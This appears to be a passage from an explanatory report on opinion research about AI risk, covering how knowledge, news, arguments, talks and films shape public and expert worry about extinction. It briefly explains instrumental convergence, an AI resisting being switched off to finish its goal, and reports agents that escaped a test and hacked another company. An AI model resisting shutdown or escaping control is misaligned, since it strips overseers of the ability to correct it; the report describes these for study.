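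Age may also explain part of the rise in optimism. Younger people may be more confident that they understand AI, and in the same survey 28 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds were optimistic, compared with 15 per cent of people aged 50 to 64. Age would not explain the rise in pessimism, though, because only 25 per cent of the youngest group were pessimistic, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 to 64.

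YouGov asked about the effects of AI in general. A pessimist in the top row may have been thinking about lost jobs or false information, so the table does not show whether people who understood more were more afraid of extinction.

### What self-rated knowledge measures

Some respondents exaggerate their knowledge, as Ipsos found when it asked about a made-up politician. If 10 per cent of a sample said they understood AI a great deal, and 6 per cent would have said so about almost anything, then more than half of that group would be exaggerating. The true share is unknown, but exaggeration distorts the top group most because that group is usually small. People who exaggerate may also prefer strong answers to other questions, which would increase the numbers of both optimists and pessimists.

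Honest respondents can misjudge their knowledge too. When Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, only 28 per cent knew that Netflix or Amazon recommendations use AI, and 36 per cent knew that Facebook's photo tagging does. In a 2022 global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 68 per cent of adults had used common tools that rely on AI, but 41 per cent did not know that these tools used it. People who think of AI only as chatbots may sincerely say that they understand AI well because they understand chatbots.

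Gillespie and colleagues measured both kinds of knowledge. People with more of either were more likely to see benefits in AI. Those who thought they knew where AI is used were also more likely to see risks, but that link was much weaker.

*A double-edged impact of AI literacy* (Na, Liu and Yan, 2026) found a similar pattern in China. The study surveyed 441 adults online and measured "AI literacy" by asking how far they agreed with 18 statements, such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", so it measured self-rated knowledge. This measure had a correlation of 0.66 with the belief that AI benefits society and 0.10 with perceived risk.

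Self-rated AI literacy shared about 44 per cent of its variation with perceived benefits (the squared correlation, 0.66²) and about 1 per cent with perceived risk (0.10²). The knowledge deficit model predicts a negative link with risk, but the correlation was slightly positive. People who rated their own literacy highly saw far more benefit in AI but no less risk.

The average literacy score in the Chinese sample was 5.83 out of 7, with little spread, so the survey compared people who were confident in their knowledge of AI with people who were very confident. Most respondents (86 per cent) were aged between 20 and 39. Everyone answered by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and a habit of agreeing would raise all the correlations between answers. Without that habit, the correlation between literacy and perceived risk might have been zero or slightly negative. The statements about risk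 covered matters such as unemployment, so the answers do not show how much people fear extinction.

How knowledge of AI relates to attitudes may depend on which uses people know about. Dreksler and colleagues report that in the 2022 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, people who were more aware of facial recognition were less likely to think its benefits outweighed the concerns, and people who were more aware of targeted advertising on social media were more concerned about it. But people who knew more about AI in science, education and healthcare tended to find those uses beneficial. People may welcome the news that AI can read medical scans but not that it can follow them through a railway station.

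### Using AI and passing a quiz about it

Michael Horowitz's 2015 experiments varied the purpose and effectiveness of autonomous weapons. He later asked whether familiarity with AI makes people accept them. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, asking how much they supported autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defence and weapons on a scale from 1 to 4. Weapons received the least support in both years, averaging 2.03 in 2020.

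For the 2020 survey, the team scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People received up to two points for using AI at home and at work, one for recognising that algorithms chose films or music for them, and up to two for correctly answering quiz questions about AI methods. The team then tested the total score and each part separately, holding other differences constant.

| Measure of familiarity | Cars | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
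|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | More support | More support | More support | No clear link |
| Uses AI at home or work | More support | More support | No clear link | More support |
| Uses AI to choose films or music | More support | More support | More support | No clear link |
| Quiz answers | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

Going from a low to a high total score raised support by 9 per cent for cars, 10 per cent for surgery and 6 per cent for cyber defence. We can learn little about experts from these estimates, since 648 of the 1,000 respondents scored 0 or 1 and only three scored 5.

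Horowitz and colleagues had expected weapons to be the exception. Americans know about killer robots from films and campaigns but have never operated one, so they lack the everyday experience that builds trust. For example, 63 per cent of people who had used ride-hailing apps a few times a year supported self-driving cars, compared with 42 per cent of those who had never used the apps.

The second row of the table fits this explanation less well. People who used AI at home or work were more supportive of autonomous weapons, although they had no more experience of weapons than anyone else. They may have supported them because they liked AI. Jungherr and colleagues found that accepting AI in war correlated most strongly with believing that AI benefits society, and people who like AI are more likely both to use it and to believe in its benefits. The link between AI use and support for autonomous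 weapons is not visible in the total score, which combines home and work use with two things that had no clear connection to that support.

The quiz may have been too hard, so the bottom row doesn't prove that real knowledge is irrelevant. The quiz asked people to identify what did and did not count as AI and machine learning. If most people guessed, their scores were largely random and would not correlate with anything. An easier quiz might have shown a connection.

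The surveys also predate chatbots. In 2020, using AI at home probably meant talking to a smart speaker. Most Americans have since used AI, so having used it no longer indicates enthusiasm, and frequency of use would be a better measure.

In the recent Chinese survey, Na and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were less willing to use chatbots for conversation and company (a correlation of −0.18). The link was stronger for medical AI (−0.42), where a mistake could harm the user's health. It isn't clear whether using AI had reassured people or whether unworried people were more willing to try it.

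### Programmers and students

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 poll, 58 per cent of Americans with experience of computer science or programming supported developing AI, compared with 31 per cent of those without. Support in the whole sample was 41 per cent, so more than a third of respondents must have claimed such experience ((41 − 31)/(58 − 31) = 0.37). Few of them can have been professional programmers, and many had probably just taken a computing course at some point. These figures also measure only support for AI, and supporters can still worry about where it leads.

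Training in AI can go with greater concern about its risks. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues asked students in April 2024 whether they agreed with the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of the 273 students who passed a reading check agreed. The 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than the 175 who had not. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one sample in 200 (p = 0.005).

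Students who had taken the class also expected faster progress. About half thought AI would be more capable than humans in almost every way within 30 years. That expectation may explain their concern, since people who doubt that AI will ever match humans have little reason to fear that it could overpower them.

The class may not have changed anyone's mind, since students choose their courses and someone already worried about AI may enrol for that reason. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team helped run the survey, so students who shared its concerns may have been more likely to respond. Computer science students were also over-represented. The survey shows only that, in this group, people with more training were no less worried.

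Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns about AI in their own words. Of the 134 concerns they categorised, 44 were about lost jobs and nine, or 7 per cent, were about extinction. When prompted, about 40 per cent of students supported making extinction risk a priority. Almost nine in ten of these students used generative AI, yet the gap between their prompted and unprompted answers resembles the one in the general public.

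Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, looked for a different gap between worrying about a risk by name and noticing it in a realistic situation. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they surveyed 139 students, most of them at one private American university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, including autonomous weapons, from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten uses of AI that didn't mention what might go wrong, and rated how risky each use was. One use involved autonomous drones that respond automatically to threats.

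| Field of study | Concern about "autonomous weapons" | Perceived risk of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (48 students) | 4.08 | 3.54 |
| Data science or analytics (68 students) | 3.99 | 3.32 |
| Other fields (23 students) | 2.74 | 3.61 |

Students in AI-related fields were clearly more concerned about the named risks. Yu and colleagues conclude that these students recognise risks less well in practice, which they call "risk underappreciation", but the evidence for this is weak. Across all ten situations, the differences between fields could easily be due to chance (p = 0.148), and on the drones the gap between the 23 other students and everyone else was only about 0.2 points.

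In the table, students in AI fields rated the label "autonomous weapons" higher than the description of the drones, and students in other fields did the reverse. Some of the latter may not have had a clear idea of an autonomous weapon until they read about a drone that acts by itself. If so, polls that use technical terms could make people without training appear unconcerned when they don't recognise the words. However, only 23 students were in other fields, so their average of 2.74 has a margin of error of about half a point, and the group mixed biologists with students of information technology and game design.

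Students in AI fields were also more willing to adopt the systems in the ten situations. Like the American graduates in the Quinnipiac poll, they were both enthusiastic and worried.

### AI experts who don't know the arguments

Many professional AI researchers don't know the main arguments about long-term AI risk, which suggests that technical knowledge doesn't necessarily lead people to understand it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or research experience in AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is researchers' slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.

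One question was about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For example, a system that designs bridges and one that books meetings both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop them from finishing their work, even though neither was designed to preserve itself. The idea is central to the fear of losing control of AI, because it suggests that a system could resist its operators even if its goal is harmless.

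Twenty-one per cent of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had "heard of" the term, but the detailed results show that more had.) The experts were more familiar with the "alignment problem", the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values, although a third had never heard of it or knew only the name.

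Experts who knew the terms were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a modest correlation of −0.23, or about 5 per cent shared variation). Field also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this subject, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap.

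Field infers that some experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the research, not because they have considered it and disagree. The survey can't distinguish this from the reverse explanation, that some experts haven't read the research because they already find the danger implausible. If the reverse is true, teaching them the terms used in the research may not change their minds.

The sample may also exaggerate the link. About 9 per cent of respondents worked on AI safety, and most of them came from a research fellowship that Field also attended. If they all knew the term, they would make up nearly half of the 21 per cent who did, and their jobs would explain both their knowledge of the term and their concern. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part, and those who cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer.

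People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one per cent of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must have reached that view without knowing the term well. Asking only about the term would have made the experts look less aware than they were, and it might do the same with the public.

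The experts also differed over how serious the risk is. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent if they think campaigners exaggerate a real problem.

### Where experts and the public disagree

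In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared American voters with AI researchers. In a more recent paper, whose current version was published in August 2025, Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each one was and how risky it would be for them personally, on scales from −100 (will not happen, or low risk) to +100 (will happen, or high risk).

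| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

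The experts rated the risks of AI lower overall, with an average of 19 against the public's 35. They thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control, but they rated the risk of people using AI for warfare or crime no lower than the public did.

"Determines warfare" could refer to autonomous weapons, software that proposes targets, or a general who follows an AI's strategy, so the item measures concern about military AI as a whole.

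Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one (119 × 15/71). If their answers to a single statement varied as much as their answers in general, an expert average in the table could be off by about 25 points in either direction. The 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is much larger than that, but the six-point gap on the risk from warfare is too small to show that experts worry more than the public about military AI.

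Some of the public's answers look careless. Participants also rated how positive or negative each development would be, and the public gave "destroys humanity" an average of −43, where −100 was the most negative answer possible. The experts gave it −81. Few Germans are likely to see a good side to extinction, so some of them probably answered without much thought. Careless answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, which makes an unlikely event look less unlikely. This may account for part of the public's likelihood rating of −20, but it can't account for their average of 18 on losing control, which is above the middle.

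Oddly, both groups also rated AI that determines warfare as riskier than AI that destroys humanity. Most people must have considered likelihood as well as severity, since extinction would rank first on severity alone. The experts' low risk rating for extinction therefore partly reflects their view that it won't happen within ten years.

The two groups also differed in gender and age. Seventy-eight per cent of the experts were men, compared with 48 per cent of the public, and the experts' median age was about 37, compared with 51. In American surveys, men tend to be less worried about AI than women, so gender may account for some of the gap. The experts came mainly from the authors' professional networks and from lists of people who had published on AI, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of it.

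Experts and the public also weigh risk differently. In Brauner and colleagues' statistical model, perceived risk lowered experts' overall judgement of AI about half as much as it lowered the public's, while perceived benefits had nearly the same effect in both groups. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is may therefore still disagree about whether it is a good thing, and explaining the dangers more clearly would not remove that disagreement.

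## What changes awareness: news, arguments and fiction

Harvard students who had taken a class on AI were more likely than others to want action on extinction risk, but a single survey couldn't show whether the class had changed their minds. Researchers can better measure such changes by questioning the same people before and after they read an article, hear an argument or attend a talk. In most of these studies, people become more worried, at least for a few minutes. It is harder to tell how much of the change comes from the content and how long it lasts.

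### One article or video

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory tested ten news items on 500 American and Dutch adults, according to Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023). The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and articles from Vox, the Washington Post and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Fifty people saw each item. Before and after seeing it, they answered the Observatory's open question about causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

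Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher. Between 26 and 64 per cent did so, depending on the item, with an average of 40 per cent. The average estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

The 40 per cent figure comes from a generous measure. Participants listed things that could kill everyone just after reading that AI could, so they only needed to remember the article to name AI. Someone who moved AI from third place to second also counts as more aware. The probability estimates depend less on memory, but participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

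Videos had a larger effect than articles (by 4.8 per cent), women responded more than men (by 4.3) and people with a bachelor's degree responded more than those without one (by 3.0). Otto doesn't specify which of the two measures these figures refer to. Graduates may take in an article more easily or accept its conclusion more readily. The education result was significant only at the usual 5 per cent level, and Georgiadis also compared people by age, country and field of work. With that many comparisons, one result of this strength could easily be due to chance.

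She didn't measure how long the effects lasted. Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half persisted here, the average estimate would settle at about 17 per cent, roughly 3 points above where it started.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven items and 350 Americans, and added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10.

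| Item | Became more aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

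The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets have more influence. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58 per cent for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, the margin of error on the difference between 52 and 30 per cent is about 19 points, which even the widest gap in the first column only just exceeds. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher would have to show everyone the same article and change only the outlet's logo.

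### Comparing readers with people who read something else

Neither of the Observatory's studies had a control group of similar people who didn't see the item. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the change would have happened anyway, for example because answering the same question twice makes people think harder about it.

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, a student named Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that read an article about AI risk. The article explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because criminals misused it or because people lost control of it. One version was frightening, one stressed hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

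All participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised ratings the most. Nine per cent of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest was a third of the control group's. If each group had 300 people, the margin of error on the 7-percentage-point difference is just under 4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

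Because Johanna assigned people at random, the groups should have started with similar views, and the articles are the only systematic difference between them. Her results support the Observatory's claim that news items can raise concern, but the effect was limited, since more than nine in ten readers of the frightening article still didn't choose the highest rating.

The frightening article raised fear more than it raised support for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Readers also found the hopeful article more credible. Support for regulation depended heavily on whether people thought regulation would work. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article per emotion, so some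 other feature of the writing could explain the differences.

Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments also found that extinction headlines raised concern only modestly. Larger effects tend to come from weaker designs. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52 per cent of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Asking people whether an article changed their minds encourages them to say yes, and they may not remember accurately what they thought before.

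### Arguments without the news story

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published by the research group AI Impacts in September 2024, tested arguments without the famous names, pictures and journalist's tone that accompany them in news items. About 500 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one short argument and answered again.

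Sixty-five per cent gave the same answer the second time, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points, from 24 per cent. In a group of 500 people, 100 would have raised their estimate and 75 would have lowered it. If each of those 175 had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

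One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was the third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling, so some participants evidently weren't judging the logic. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

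The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more often when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. They gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1 per cent".

Arguments about human activity getting out of hand, such as people using AI as a catastrophic tool, raised estimates the most, followed by arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent. This fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. The least effective argument was that experts take the danger seriously. It cited a 5 per cent chance of extinction as an example of their views, and a reader of the results suggested that this figure lowered estimates, since many participants had started well above it.

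In an earlier round with 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on average. The change is large, but AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between rounds may have contributed. An article that presents only the case for worry may therefore raise concern more than a real public debate, in which people hear both sides.

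### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 an audience at Harvard heard both sides of the debate about AI risk, though the main speaker, Nate Soares, strongly favoured one side. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that chatbots understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

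In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

The median, or middle answer, rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. A few people moving to the next range can therefore shift the median by 20 points. Sixty-one per cent of the audience didn't change their answer.

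The amount of change depended on how much people had heard about the subject before.

| Heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. A plausible explanation is that the arguments were new to them, while others had already taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from two people and is probably not meaningful.

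However, the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Some people may have realised during the talk how little they knew, and those who had just changed their minds may have been especially likely to say they had heard only "a little".

The audience also chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the talk raised this to 96 per cent. In other surveys, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement in 2023, and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Much of the gap between the audience and other people therefore existed before Soares spoke, although some of it may reflect the dates of the surveys.

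Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people answered only the first survey. The average change is too high if unimpressed listeners were more likely to skip the second. The study had no control group and no follow-up after the second survey. Soares has an interest in finding that his arguments persuade people, though the published results include the experts whose views moved the other way.

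### Do films make people fear AI?

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten the public with images from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in a 2018 paper. As they explain on the website Good Authority, they compared people's answers when the question used the phrase "killer robots" and when it didn't. They also asked people which science-fiction films and series they had seen, putting this question before the ones about weapons for half of the sample and after them for the other half.

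Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions made a significant difference to people's opposition. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking about films first increased opposition further, but only among the keenest fans. Young and Carpenter conclude that most opposition comes from real worries about the weapons. When people explained their views in their own words, they mentioned moral and tactical objections far more often than films.

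This is good evidence that the campaigners' label has little effect. It is weaker evidence about the films, because the researchers could randomise the wording and the order but not what people had watched over the previous thirty years. Even people who have never seen *The Terminator* probably know its story, so there may be no group that hasn't been exposed to it.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 and asked whether entertainment media depict AI realistically. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24 per cent) believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 per cent) who found them unrealistic. The odds of holding this belief were about 1.3 times as high in the first group.

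The 5-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about 7 points. Nader and colleagues report a much stronger statistical result (p = 0.005), perhaps because their test also included people with no opinion about the portrayals. People who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI, which seems to conflict with the idea that films frighten their viewers. Those who said they got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

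Even a large gap wouldn't show that films cause the belief. Someone who already thinks that AI could take over the world will naturally find *The Terminator* more realistic. A third trait can also produce the gap, just as age can produce one between graduates and non-graduates. In the invented group below, 60 per cent of people keen on technology and 20 per cent of everyone else believe that AI could take over, whatever films they watch.

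| | Watch a lot of science fiction | Watch little |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on technology | 48 of 80 believe it | 12 of 20 |
| Not keen | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Everyone | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

Viewers are 24 percentage points more likely to hold the belief only because people keen on technology watch more science fiction. If a researcher tossed a coin to decide who watched, each group would contain about 50 keen people and 50 others. About 40 people in each group would then hold the belief, so the gap would disappear.

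When researchers can't assign people to groups at random, they can follow the same people over time. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues interviewed a probability sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. They tested whether people's habits at the start predicted how their support for AI changed, controlling for their original views and many other traits.

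People who followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive than those who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while watching science fiction did not by itself predict any change. Brewer and colleagues attribute the effect of news to the tone of the coverage, since 55 per cent of the news stories in that period presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger. If they are right, the alarming coverage of 2026 could have the opposite effect on the same readers.

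This design is better than a single survey because it controls for any differences between people that already existed in March. It can't control for something that made some people's views change faster, such as a new job in computing. The study also measured support for AI, not fear of extinction.

Films could still influence what people can imagine. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) used interviews with young adults to explore how science fiction influences both the futures people can picture and those they think likely. A film could therefore lead someone to write "robots" in answer to the Observatory's open question without making them think such a future is more likely. To detect this effect, a survey would need to measure both what people can imagine and what they think likely.

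### What happened before the rise of 2026

The share of the Observatory's American respondents who named AI unprompted rose by 10 points between December 2025 and about August 2026. Prompted polls found widespread worry in September. Given the dates, the same news can't explain both the rise and the worry.

| Date | Event or survey |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 24% name AI as a possible cause of extinction |
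| February 2026 | Anthropic and the Pentagon are in dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked another company |
| About August 2026 | 34% name AI as a possible cause of extinction |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigns and calls both irresponsible |
| Following days | Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown |
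| 13 to 15 September 2026 | Public First finds that 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity |

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered the September warnings. The warnings can't have caused the rise to 34 per cent, because the Observatory had already measured it, but they may have affected Public First's results. The Blaze reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence earlier in September, and that President Trump rejected the idea.

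The Observatory attributes the rise to heavy coverage of the escaped agents and faster progress in AI. This fits the order of events, but so do other explanations, since the eight months between its two surveys also included the military's use of AI in the war with Iran and the growing use of chatbots. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a less plausible cause, because an event can only change the answers of people who hear about it. In February about 44 per cent of Americans had heard more than "not much" about the dispute. For it alone to have produced a 10-point rise, almost a quarter of them would have had to start naming AI as a cause of extinction, although the dispute wasn't about extinction.

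Warnings can also have unexpected effects. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent alarmed many commentators, but it might have reassured some of the Americans whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024, who had already put the danger at 24 per cent on average. Politics may also change how people respond. YouGov found that worry grew among liberals but not among conservatives, who lived through the same events but may have followed different news.

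Another possible influence is *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, hopes it will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* criticises the film for absorbing the panic about AI instead of investigating it. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be a poor way to measure the film's influence, because people already worried about AI are probably more likely to watch it.

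A researcher could avoid this by offering a free viewing to a randomly chosen half of a large sample. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people with the offer watch the film, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and that a month later 37 per cent of those with the offer and 34 per cent of the others name AI as a threat. The offer has raised the share who watched by 30 points and the share who name AI by 3. If the offer affects people only by getting them to watch, the film raised awareness by 10 points (3/0.30) among those who watched because of the offer. The researcher must compare everyone who got the offer, including people who ignored it, with everyone who didn't, because chance decided only who got the offer. The study would need about 2,000 people in each half to get even a 3-point margin of error on the 3-point difference.

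Researchers can't randomly choose which countries hear about escaped AI agents, but pollsters could ask the Observatory's question of 100 randomly chosen Americans every day. Each week's figure would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a sudden 10-point jump would show up within a week or two of its cause. A slow rise without jumps would suggest a gradual cause, such as people's own experience of better AI. Even daily interviews couldn't separate the effects of Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate, which came only a few days apart.
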